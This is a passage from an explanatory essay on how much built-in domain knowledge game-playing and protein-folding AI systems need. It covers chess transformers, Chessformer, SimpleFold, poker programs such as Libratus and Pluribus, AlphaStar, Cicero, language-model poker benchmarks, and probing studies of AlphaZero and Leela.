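Part of the disagreement between Marcus and Sutton is about what counts as built-in knowledge. Marcus includes tree search, while Sutton treats Deep Blue's search as a general method. Tree search is general enough to work for many games, but it helps only where a program can predict the result of each action. So a designer who builds it in is relying on a fact about the task, even if the code contains nothing specific to chess.

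AlphaGo Zero also became part of a long-running debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a few simple, general designs to drive AI progress, while Hanson expected it to depend more on accumulating many tools and specialised knowledge. In October 2017, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view, because a simple design had surpassed the whole human tradition of Go play within days. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that these had not come close to producing general intelligence. He doubted that AlphaGo Zero was anywhere near the last tool needed to produce it.

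Yudkowsky was right that AlphaGo Zero's simple design made human Go knowledge unnecessary. But Go supplied unlimited practice games with clear results, so we can infer little from it about how much specialised knowledge other tasks require. AlphaFold 2, which came three years later, used a great deal of specialised knowledge.

### Chess without search

A *transformer* is a general-purpose network design that most language models use. It splits its input into units called tokens and uses *attention* to update each token with information from the others. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a fairly standard transformer could play chess without search.

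"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" describes a transformer trained to predict the scores that the chess engine Stockfish 16 gives to moves. The training positions came from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in each position, producing 15.3 billion scores, which would have taken about 24 years without running in parallel. The transformer receives a text description of a position and a move, and predicts the move's score. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without working through the opponent's replies.

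The largest network, with 270 million parameters (adjustable weights), reached a rating of 2,895 against people in blitz, a fast form of chess. The median grandmaster's blitz rating on Lichess is 2,730, according to a paper on a different chess network, *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026). The largest network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. It could not have done this by memorising positions, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data.

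The network's Lichess rating was 2,895 against people but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two ratings may not be on the same scale, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (*Beyond Search-Imitation*, 2026) think that calling such networks "grandmaster" level goes beyond the evidence. Nobody has tested them at the slow time controls of classical chess, which would be needed to settle the claim. The 2,895 rating is impressive but does not show that the network is superhuman at chess.

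A tournament between programs gives a better idea of what search still adds. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero used 400 simulations per move when they searched.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | 2,299 | not applicable |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training scores | not applicable | 2,711 |

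The transformer was rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, for an expected score of about 0.09 per game. Making the network bigger helped less and less. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and roughly doubling that to 270 million added another 40. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether a still larger network would close the gap.

The program also used Stockfish, a search-based chess engine, to choose some of its moves, but only in overwhelmingly won positions. In these positions, the network often couldn't distinguish between several winning moves and switched among them without finishing the game. When its top five moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program used Stockfish to choose among them.

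### Putting the geometry back

Chess transformers improved further when designers built more chess structure into them. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) found in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that a transformer's strength depends heavily on how its attention mechanism represents the position of each square. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of their design.

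Chessformer uses one token for each of the 64 squares. An ordinary transformer decides how much square i should attend to square j by comparing two lists of numbers, q and k, that it computes from the tokens. Chessformer adds a term B for the relationship between the squares:

score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d + B(i, j)

Here d is the length of the lists. The network computes B afresh for each position by mixing a set of learned 64-by-64 templates. For a rook, B might favour the squares a rook's move away, while the first term picks out important pieces, so together they can point to a piece worth attacking. In one part of the network, B covered many kinds of movement in the opening and mainly king moves in the endgame. The network learned these relationships itself. The designers gave it a convenient place to store them but did not program in how rooks or kings move.

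To isolate the effect of B, Monroe and colleagues trained small networks of about 4 million parameters on the same games. The version with B was 83 Elo points stronger than a baseline that learned a code for each square, and a smaller version with B matched the baseline using about 60% of the parameters and computation. This is clean evidence that domain structure helps at a given size, but it doesn't show that the advantage would persist in much larger networks, which is what Sutton's argument is about.

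The full-size Chessformer, with 191 million parameters, scored 2,374 without search, 75 points more than Ruoss's largest network. It used about 1/56 of the computation per move, mainly because it ran once per position instead of once per legal move. The architecture may not account for all 75 points, because the two networks had different teachers. Chessformer learned from games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself using search. When Monroe and colleagues trained students on games from Leela networks with different architectures, the students were almost equally strong, which suggests that a teacher's strength matters far more than its architecture.

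The full Leela engine, which uses search, was also more than 100 points stronger with Chessformer than with an older convolutional network. Leela then beat Stockfish in the final of a knockout tournament.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to make a Chessformer network stronger than its teacher through self-play without search. Their best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8. They warn that this figure is probably too high because they picked the best of many attempts. In a separate test, training the network on puzzles raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its playing strength by 258 Elo points, so puzzle scores are a poor guide to how well these networks play whole games.

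### How much structure protein prediction needs

The AlphaFold 2 team tested their design by retraining it with parts missing. Removing a single part usually did limited damage. Removing both recycling and the geometric attention in the structure module did much more damage, which suggests that each could partly make up for the other. Tests like these show how much a part contributes to one design with one set of training data, but a different design with far more data might work without it.

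Later systems supply some of that evidence. ESMFold, which Meta researchers published in 2023, replaced the aligned sequences with a protein language model, a network that learned statistical patterns from millions of separate sequences. It kept the table of pairs and the triangle updates. AlphaFold 3 dropped the rigid backbone pieces and processed the aligned sequences much less, but it also kept the table and the triangle updates.

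Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, went further. Their model, from Apple, has no aligned sequences, table of pairs or triangle updates. It consists almost entirely of standard transformer blocks, and it learned by a method closely related to AlphaFold 3's diffusion. In training, the designers mixed a known structure x with random noise ε,

x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

and the network learned to predict x − ε, the direction from noise to structure. To make a prediction, SimpleFold starts with noise (t = 0) and follows the predicted directions in small steps until t = 1. AlphaFold 2's structure module treats rotated copies of a protein as equivalent by design. SimpleFold had to learn this from training structures that its designers had turned at random.

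Wang and colleagues compared the models on the 183 proteins in CAMEO22 and a harder set of 70 from CASP14. The scores are average GDT scores out of 100.

| Model | Source of evolutionary evidence | Pairs and triangles | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | aligned sequences | yes | 84.4 | 78.3 |
| ESMFold | protein language model | yes | 82.6 | 62.2 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | protein language model | no | 80.2 | 63.9 |
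| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | protein language model | no | 74.6 | 51.3 |

The largest SimpleFold, which has no triangle updates, did about as well as ESMFold, so a model that relies on a protein language model doesn't seem to need them. Both were far behind AlphaFold 2 on the CASP14 proteins. Aligned sequences probably explain much of the gap, because RoseTTAFold2, which also uses them, scored 74.0. AlphaFold 2 could also use known structures of similar proteins, which Wang and colleagues think helped it. In this comparison, the input representation seems to have mattered more than the architecture, though the models also differ in size and training data.

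Scaling up improved SimpleFold, but with diminishing returns. Going from 100 million to 1.6 billion parameters on the same data raised its CASP14 score from 51.3 to 63.0. The 3-billion-parameter version, with nearly twice as many parameters and over four times as many training structures, gained only another 0.9 points. It still scored below AlphaFold 2, which has about 93 million parameters, despite being about thirty times as large, not counting the 3 billion parameters in its protein language model.

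SimpleFold's more general design did have an advantage with flexible proteins. AlphaFold 2 learned to predict a single best structure for each sequence, while SimpleFold can generate many. The correlation between predicted flexibility and flexibility in physical simulations was 0.44 for SimpleFold and 0.10 for AlphaFold 2.

Scale may also be reducing the need for aligned sequences, as Sutton would predict. ESMFold2, whose language model learned from billions of sequences, has since matched AlphaFold 3 on antibody complexes without using aligned sequences.

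### What the teacher passes on

SimpleFold and the chess transformers have simpler architectures than earlier systems, or do without search, but they learned from systems with more built-in domain knowledge. Ruoss's network learned to reproduce scores that Stockfish 16 computed by searching with the exact rules of chess. Stockfish 16's evaluation network had in turn learned from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human chess heuristics. Some human knowledge of chess could therefore reach the transformer through the scores without being programmed in.

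The same applies to SimpleFold. Its largest version trained on about 9 million structures, of which only about 160,000 came from experiments. The rest were high-confidence predictions, mainly by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. Both programs use triangle updates, and ESMFold had trained partly on AlphaFold 2's predictions. When Wang and colleagues trained a smaller SimpleFold on different amounts of data, its accuracy tended to rise as they added more predicted structures. So SimpleFold shows that a program can predict structures fairly well without triangle updates once other programs have used them to produce millions of examples, but not that researchers could have reached this point without ever using them.

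A fairer test would compare AlphaFold 2 with a general architecture, both trained only on laboratory structures and unlabelled sequences. The equivalent test in chess would train a network on game results alone, with no search in either the network or its teacher. Miłosz and colleagues used self-play without search, but started from a network already trained by a teacher that used search.

Chessformer relies less on human knowledge than Ruoss's network does. Its training games came from Leela, which follows AlphaZero's method of starting from random play, so they conveyed the rules and the results of search but not human strategy. Protein researchers can't do the same, because even a model trained on another model's predictions ultimately depends on laboratory work. This limits how far the bitter lesson applies, since cheaper computation can produce more predicted structures but can't confirm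 them.

A system with very little domain structure can still be narrow. Ruoss's network has a design close to that of a language model, but it accepts only chess positions and moves. Monroe and colleagues also used Chessformer to predict human players' moves, and it was right 57.1% of the time. They used the same basic design for both tasks but trained separate networks.

SimpleFold's protein language model generalizes slightly further. It was trained only on sequences, but what it learned was useful for predicting structures. This transfer was only from one protein task to another, and using it required training a second large network.

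## Poker and StarCraft without models of opponents' minds

Chess and Go players see the whole position, but poker players hide their cards from each other. They have to bet without knowing how strong the opponent's hand is, and they can *bluff* by betting on a weak hand as if it were strong. People have long thought bluffing depends on psychology as well as calculation. Fortune (2019) wrote that deception, luck and psychology can matter as much in poker as pure intellect, and GeekWire said bluffing seems "peculiarly human". John von Neumann, who founded modern game theory, said that real life consists of bluffing and of asking yourself "what is the other man going to think I mean to do".

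The poker programs that beat professionals from 2016 onwards did so without understanding people, though it had been natural to expect that a strong program would need to. They could do this because von Neumann's question has a mathematical answer that doesn't depend on who the opponent is.

### Bluffing without psychology

In a toy version of the last round of betting, the pot holds $100. Ann's hand is equally likely to be unbeatable or worthless, and Ben's is somewhere in between. Ann can bet $100 or check (decline to bet). If she bets, Ben can call by putting in $100, or fold and give up the pot. Ann always bets her unbeatable hands, so she only has to decide how often to bluff. The table gives her average winnings per hand.

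| What Ann does with worthless hands | Ben always folds to a bet | Ben always calls |
|---|---|---|
| never bets | $50 | $100 |
| bets half of them | $75 | $75 |
| bets all of them | $100 | $50 |

If Ann never bluffs, Ben can fold whenever she bets, and she wins only the pot. If she always bluffs, he can call every time. But if she bluffs with half her worthless hands, she averages $75 whatever Ben does. Ben's best protection is to call half her bets, which holds Ann to an average of $75 however often she bluffs.

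These two strategies are **equilibrium strategies**, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own. Ann can work hers out from the size of the pot and the bet, without knowing what Ben is thinking. But she must be unpredictable, so she might flip a coin to decide whether to bluff.

Poker with two players is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. If the players take turns in each seat, a player using an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average to anyone, even an opponent who knows the strategy and can see everything except the hidden cards and the coin flips that randomize the player's choices. To see why, suppose player A averages v when both players use their equilibrium strategies. By definition, player B can't gain by switching strategies, and since B's gains are A's losses, A still averages at least v after any switch. And v must be 0, because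 the players alternate seats and one who averaged less could copy the other's strategy and break even.

### Regret matching

The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time. A program can find this by *regret matching*. After each game, it works out how much better it would have done with each of the three moves, and adds these regrets to running totals R. It then plays each move a with probability

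p(a) = R(a) / (sum of the totals)

Negative totals count as zero, and if no total is positive, the program picks at random.

Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the program plays rock against paper, scoring −1. The regret for rock is 0, because that is the move it played. Paper would have drawn, for a regret of 0 − (−1) = 1, and scissors would have won, for a regret of 1 − (−1) = 2. The regrets add up to 3, so next time the program plays rock with probability 0, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

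Suppose an opponent exploits this by playing rock, and the program plays scissors and loses. The new regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors, so the totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the next mix is 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. If two copies of the program play each other for long enough, each one's average regret shrinks towards zero, so neither could have done noticeably better with any fixed strategy against what the other played on average. In a two-player zero-sum game, their *average* strategies are therefore close to an equilibrium, although the mix at any one moment may still be lopsided.

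### From regret matching to poker

The main test for poker programs was *heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em*, a two-player game. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer reveals five shared cards over four betting rounds. Players can bet any whole number of chips up to their full stack, so the game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, each a different combination of the player's own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far.

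*Counterfactual regret minimisation*, or CFR, keeps separate regrets for each decision point. The program plays against itself, starting at random. Because it knows both players' strategies, it can work out what would have happened after each action that a player didn't take. If it currently takes each action b with probability p(b), and v(b) is the average result of taking it, the regret for action a changes by

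v(a) − Σ p(b) v(b)

Suppose a player who faces a bet currently folds half the time, calls a quarter of the time and raises a quarter of the time. From that point on, folding is worth 0 chips, calling 120 and raising −40. The current mix is worth 0 + 30 − 10 = 20 chips, so the regrets for folding, calling and raising change by −20, +100 and −60. If these are the first regrets at that decision point, the program will always call there until later games change the totals.

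CFR was practical for smaller games, and in 2015 it near-optimally solved a version of hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10¹³ decision points. Programs for the no-limit game first shrank it by *abstraction*, which groups similar hands and bets and treats each group as one. Treating bets of $100 and $101 as the same makes little difference, but errors from cruder groupings add up. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that four programs of this type could lose more than 300 big blinds per 100 hands to an opponent who knew their strategies, compared with 75 for a player who folds every hand. (A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.)

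Searching during play, as chess programs do, is not enough to remedy this, because ordinary search breaks down when information is hidden. Suppose one player in rock-paper-scissors moves first and conceals the move. If that player's search assumes that the opponent will then play rock, paper and scissors equally often, all three moves appear to be worth exactly 0. The search might settle on always playing rock, and an opponent who noticed would always play paper. In hidden-information games, the value of a position depends on how often the player would have reached it with each possible hand.

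### DeepStack and Libratus

DeepStack, from universities in Canada and the Czech Republic, avoided this by computing a new strategy each time it acted. It runs CFR on the next few actions and uses a neural network to estimate what happens after that. The network takes the pot size, the shared cards and how likely each player is to hold each hand, and estimates the value of every possible hand for both players rather than a single score for the position. It learned from about 11 million randomly generated poker situations that a solver had worked out, without any human games.

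Between decisions, DeepStack keeps two lists. One gives the probability of each hand it could hold, as someone who knew its strategy would infer from its bets. The other gives the amount the opponent could expect to win with each hand they might have. DeepStack then looks for a strategy that keeps the opponent's expected winnings with each hand from exceeding the listed amount. It doesn't keep a running estimate of which hand the opponent probably has.

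Moravčík and colleagues proved that this method gets as close to equilibrium as desired if the network is accurate enough and CFR runs for long enough. But to play at normal speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the program that played people. A technique that had found huge weaknesses in earlier programs found none in DeepStack.

In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries. It won 49 big blinds per 100 hands; professionals consider 5 a sizable margin. Only 11 players finished the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of those players by a statistically significant margin. These results are strong evidence that DeepStack could beat professionals, but weaker evidence that it was superhuman, because its opponents did not specialize in the two-player game. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie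 Mellon University made this criticism when they described their own program, Libratus, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018).

Libratus computed a *blueprint* strategy in advance, using CFR on an abstract version of the game, and replaced it with a more detailed strategy once a hand reached the third betting round. To keep the new strategy safe, it solved a modified game in which the opponent could either play on or accept the value of their hand under the blueprint. If the new strategy gave away too much against some hand, an opponent holding that hand would choose to play on, which would reveal the flaw. Against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, the blueprint alone lost by 0.8 ± 1.5 big blinds per 100 hands, while the full program won by 6.3 ± 2.8.

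In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four top specialists, who split $200,000 in prize money based on their results. It won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and beat each of them. The match is the best evidence that a program became superhuman at two-player no-limit poker. The project used about 25 million processor-core hours in total, over half of them for experiments and evaluation, according to Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus* (2017).

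### Pluribus and the missing guarantee

The guarantee fails with more than two players because the proof relied on B's gains being A's losses. If a third player, C, is at the table, B can make a bad change that costs both B and A money, and C collects it.

There may also be many equilibria, and strategies taken from different ones may not form an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes a different one and takes their place in it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced. CFR is also no longer guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

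Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed only to beat professionals at six-player poker. Their program, Pluribus, starts with a blueprint strategy learned from self-play and searches for better moves during play. Where the search stops, it lets each player choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint and versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. An unbalanced strategy would probably do badly against at least one of these. Before acting, Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could have, so that its bets reveal as little as possible about the one it holds.

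Pluribus played in two formats. In one, it played against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won over $1 million at poker. In the other, five copies of it played against one professional, either Darren Elias or Chris Ferguson.

| Program | Human opponents | Hands | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 49.2 | one graphics card during play |
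| Libratus | 4 specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 14.7 | 25 million core hours in total |
| Pluribus, one copy | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 4.8 | 12,400 core hours for the blueprint, two processors during play |
| Pluribus, five copies | 2 professionals, one at a time | 10,000 | 3.2 | as above |

The blueprint would have cost about $144 to compute on rented machines. Libratus's initial strategy took about 6 million core hours, nearly 500 times as many as the blueprint. Strong poker play therefore doesn't require as much computation as AlphaGo or Libratus used.

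Pluribus was very probably better than these professionals, but the evidence is thinner than for Libratus. Its win rate of 4.8 has a standard error of 2.5, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 9.7, even after a statistical correction for the luck of the cards. The second experiment also favoured Pluribus, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for both results. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that Pluribus won at a lower rate than the two-player programs, but that is a weaker reason for caution, because the formats and opponents differed and the rates aren't directly comparable.

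Nobody has proved why the method works with six players. One plausible reason is that most players fold early, so many hands soon come down to two people. Another is that players can't make deals with each other during a hand.

### What the poker programs leave out

The poker programs do have something in common with a player who wonders what the opponent is thinking. Pluribus assigns probabilities to the hands each player could hold, considers several ways the others might continue, and accounts for what its own bets would reveal. This could be called a minimal model of other players.

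But Pluribus applies the same model to every opponent, and its fixed strategy doesn't depend on who they are or how they usually play. If a player has bluffed on the last ten hands, Pluribus responds to their next bet as it would to the same bet from someone who never bluffs. It also doesn't represent what a particular player believes, or whether they are tired or upset about losing. The professionals, by contrast, could follow each player under a constant alias for 12 days. Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady throughout, which suggests that the professionals didn't find an exploitable weakness.

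Libratus came slightly closer to tracking habits. Each night during the match, it identified the bet sizes the four professionals used most and computed better responses to some of them. Most of these improvements would work against any opponent, but Brown and Sandholm concede that one version of the procedure could be seen as exploiting opponents, since it assumed they would keep using a certain bet size. Libratus used the resulting strategy only when an opponent chose that size most of the time.

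Ignoring an opponent's habits can mean winning less. In the toy game, Ann could win $100 a hand by always bluffing if Ben always folds, or by never bluffing if he always calls. Her equilibrium strategy wins $75 in both cases. But exploiting Ben is risky because he may change. If Ann always bluffs and Ben starts calling, her average drops to $50.

Equilibrium strategies still profit from many poker mistakes, such as folding a strong hand, because these lose money against almost any sensible opponent, but they don't win as much as they could. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that outside small games, computer methods for exploiting opponents need far too many hands to compete with people. A professional at a table of beginners might therefore win more than Pluribus would. The matches show that these programs are superhuman at beating experts, but not that they are better than people at winning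 money from weak players, where psychology may well be useful.

### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Each player commands one of three races with different units and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's AlphaStar, which had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step of a game that takes thousands of steps.

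In a game like StarCraft, strategy A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. A program trained by ordinary self-play, which keeps learning to beat its latest version, may therefore cycle through strategies without getting better overall. AlphaStar instead trained in a *league* of 12 learning agents.

- Three *main agents*, one per race, played against the whole league, including past versions, and more often against opponents that beat them.
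- Three *main exploiters* played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six *league exploiters* looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

The exploiters didn't need to be good all-round players. If one found a trick that beat a main agent, the main agent would face that trick repeatedly and learn to defend against it. Training took 44 days, used 32 TPUs for each agent, and saved almost 900 different players.

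Unlike Pluribus, AlphaStar depended heavily on human games. It first learned to imitate them, which alone put it above 84% of ranked players, and later training penalised it for departing too far from human play. In a simplified test, the method reached a rating of 1,540 with its full use of human data and 149 with none. Random exploration would almost never produce the thousands of correct actions needed to build an air force and use it well.

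AlphaStar then played anonymously on the official online server, under speed limits that a professional player had approved. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of players.

AlphaStar was not superhuman, because some people were still rated higher. On the scale by Morris and colleagues, it would be Level 4 rather than Level 5. As Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, the anonymous games also didn't test whether AlphaStar would play as well against opponents who could study it. Earlier in 2019, Brown and Sandholm had already noted that people had learned to beat StarCraft II programs, as they had OpenAI Five at Dota 2. They suggested that this happened because the training methods, unlike those for two-player poker, were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The league's exploiters looked for such weaknesses in advance, but they could find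 only some of them.

### Diplomacy, where players need each other

Poker and StarCraft programs can treat every other player as an opponent. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe, and a player who never cooperates will usually do badly. Players negotiate in private, then write down their moves and reveal them all at once. They often need others to support their attacks, but no rule forces players to keep their promises.

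A program that learns Diplomacy only by playing copies of itself may learn to cooperate in ways that people don't recognise. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver trained entirely on the left would be dangerous in France. To cooperate with people, a program has to predict what they will actually do, not just what an ideal player would do.

Meta's Cicero, described in *Science* in 2022, therefore learned from human games. It combined a language model that read and wrote messages with a planning system that predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation. The planner looked for strong moves but stayed close to what people would plausibly do. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

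Cicero was a strong player but not superhuman, and it was narrow because all of this machinery was for playing Diplomacy. Unlike Pluribus, it needed predictions of human behaviour that took into account what a particular person had just said. Beating professionals at poker is therefore poor evidence that a program could negotiate a contract without understanding people, even though both involve hidden information and bluffing.

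### Language models at poker

Unlike Pluribus, language models are trained on a great deal of text about people and poker but are not built to compute equilibria. In February 2026, Kaggle, a competition platform owned by Google, held a two-player poker tournament for the top eight models on its poker leaderboard. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presented it as a test of inferring opponents' hands and adapting to their playing styles. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that OpenAI's o3 won a separate five-day event for nine chatbots, but that most of the models struggled with bluffing and basic arithmetic. Such tournaments rank language models against one another, so the winner may still be far weaker than a specialised program.

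*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the gap. Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays an approximate equilibrium strategy. The results below are adjusted for luck.

| Player | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −17.8 |
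| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 |
| folding every hand | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |

GPT-4, from 2023, lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. The best models of early 2026 played much better, but still lost about three times as fast as a strong professional wins. GTO Wizard sells poker training, and its claim that its program is superhuman rests on a win over another program, Slumbot, rather than on matches against people. The language models lost by so much that this hardly affects the conclusion about them.

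Some mistakes were surprisingly basic, such as when GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. A deeper problem was that the models seemed to base their play only on the hand they had, and not on the range of hands that they or the opponent might have. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best cards. This is like never bluffing in the toy game, and an opponent who noticed could simply fold. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also found that language models lose to traditional poker algorithms, and that their actions sometimes don't match their own reasoning.

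GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it never exploited GPT-5.3's predictable re-raises. A professional who spotted the pattern could probably have won more than 16 big blinds per 100 hands.

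## What has been found inside game-playing networks

The argument from narrow success assumes that the winning programs have no general cognition. This is easy to check for Deep Blue, because people wrote its evaluation function and can say what each part measures. It is harder to check for AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, whose weights came from training. Researchers have looked inside these networks because their play doesn't reveal whether they have memorised good moves, plan ahead, or contain some wider understanding that chess doesn't require.

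### Probes and patches

When a network processes a chess position, each unit in each layer produces a number, called its *activation*. Each of AlphaZero's main layers has 16,384 of them. A **linear probe** is a simple formula that tries to read a fact about the position from one layer's activations z:

prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Suppose researchers want to know if a layer encodes whether a player can capture the enemy queen. They label thousands of positions, adjust the probe's weights w and constant b until its predictions fit the labels, and test it on new positions, all without changing the network. Because the probe's formula is so simple, a good result suggests that the network has already done most of the computation. As a check, researchers also train probes on the raw board and on an untrained network, which should give worse results.

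A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. **Activation patching** tests whether it does. Researchers run the network on a position, then on a copy with a small change, such as a missing pawn. They then repeat the first run, replacing the activations at one place in the network with those from the second. If the network's top move changes, the network was using information stored there.

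*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) shows why the second kind of test matters. Kshirsagar trained a language model to play chess. Before choosing a move, the model computes several lists of numbers that researchers often assume work as a scratchpad. When Kshirsagar replaced them with a single fixed list unrelated to the board, the model played legal moves about as often as before.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

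AlphaZero learned chess from self-play alone, so it must have developed any human concepts in its network independently. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts with linear probes. The concepts included parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety, and 116 that they programmed themselves, such as whether a pawn is pinned to its king. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of 20 layers and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. They used up to 100,000 positions from human games for this and tested the probes on held-out positions.

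Many of the concepts were hard to read from the network for about the first 32,000 of its million training steps, then quickly became easier. In a longer version from 2021, probes could predict Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). A few concepts stayed unreadable to these probes, and the poorly predicted ones were often about pawns, though a more flexible probe might have found them.

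The network also showed signs of looking at least one move ahead. Probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening immediate checkmate. The largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score were also evidence of this. In 12 positions the probe rated White's chances far above Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore an imminent capture because its search will play it out, but AlphaZero's activations seem to already account for it.

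McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that all of this evidence is correlational. The network might contain something that tends to accompany king safety in real games, rather than king safety itself. But the overlap with human concepts is broad enough to suggest that many of those concepts are useful to any strong player, human or not.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can only find concepts that someone has thought to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ones that people didn't already have. They took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with lines that the search rejected. For each concept, they looked for a list of weights v, mostly zeros, that satisfied

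v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the preferred and rejected lines. Such a v picks out something that is more present in the good plan than in the bad one.

The first filter kept a candidate concept only if it was teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved on new positions after training on examples of it. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest because they fitted the patterns in human games at least as well as the patterns in AlphaZero's games.

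Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on three or four concepts each, with four puzzles per concept. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried a new set. Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

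In one puzzle, AlphaZero puts a bishop where a pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The detour, which seems to waste time, lures the pawn forward and weakens the cover around Black's king. This makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea "clever".

The grandmasters' total rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52, but this is weak evidence that they learned the specific concepts. Nearly half of the gain came from one player, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players might have just learned to guess the kind of move AlphaZero plays. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would help rule this out. Schut and colleagues made that kind of comparison for the student networks, which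 learned much more from examples of the concept than from random positions. The preprint said the grandmasters' results "show" an improvement, and the 2025 journal version changed this to "suggest".

The student networks improved on positions they had not trained on, so they learned something more general from AlphaZero than a list of moves. This counts against simple memorisation.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

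Leela's policy network plays well even without tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether the network looks ahead internally. They started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those a weaker network could solve, since these might not need look-ahead. They also removed those Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500.

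In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, it should have information about h4 before any piece has moved there. Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, so Jenner and colleagues could patch the activations one square at a time.

- *Patching.* In layer 10, patching the square where the player's next move but one would land (h4 in the example) hurt the correct first move badly. The average effect was equivalent to lowering its probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares not directly involved had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.
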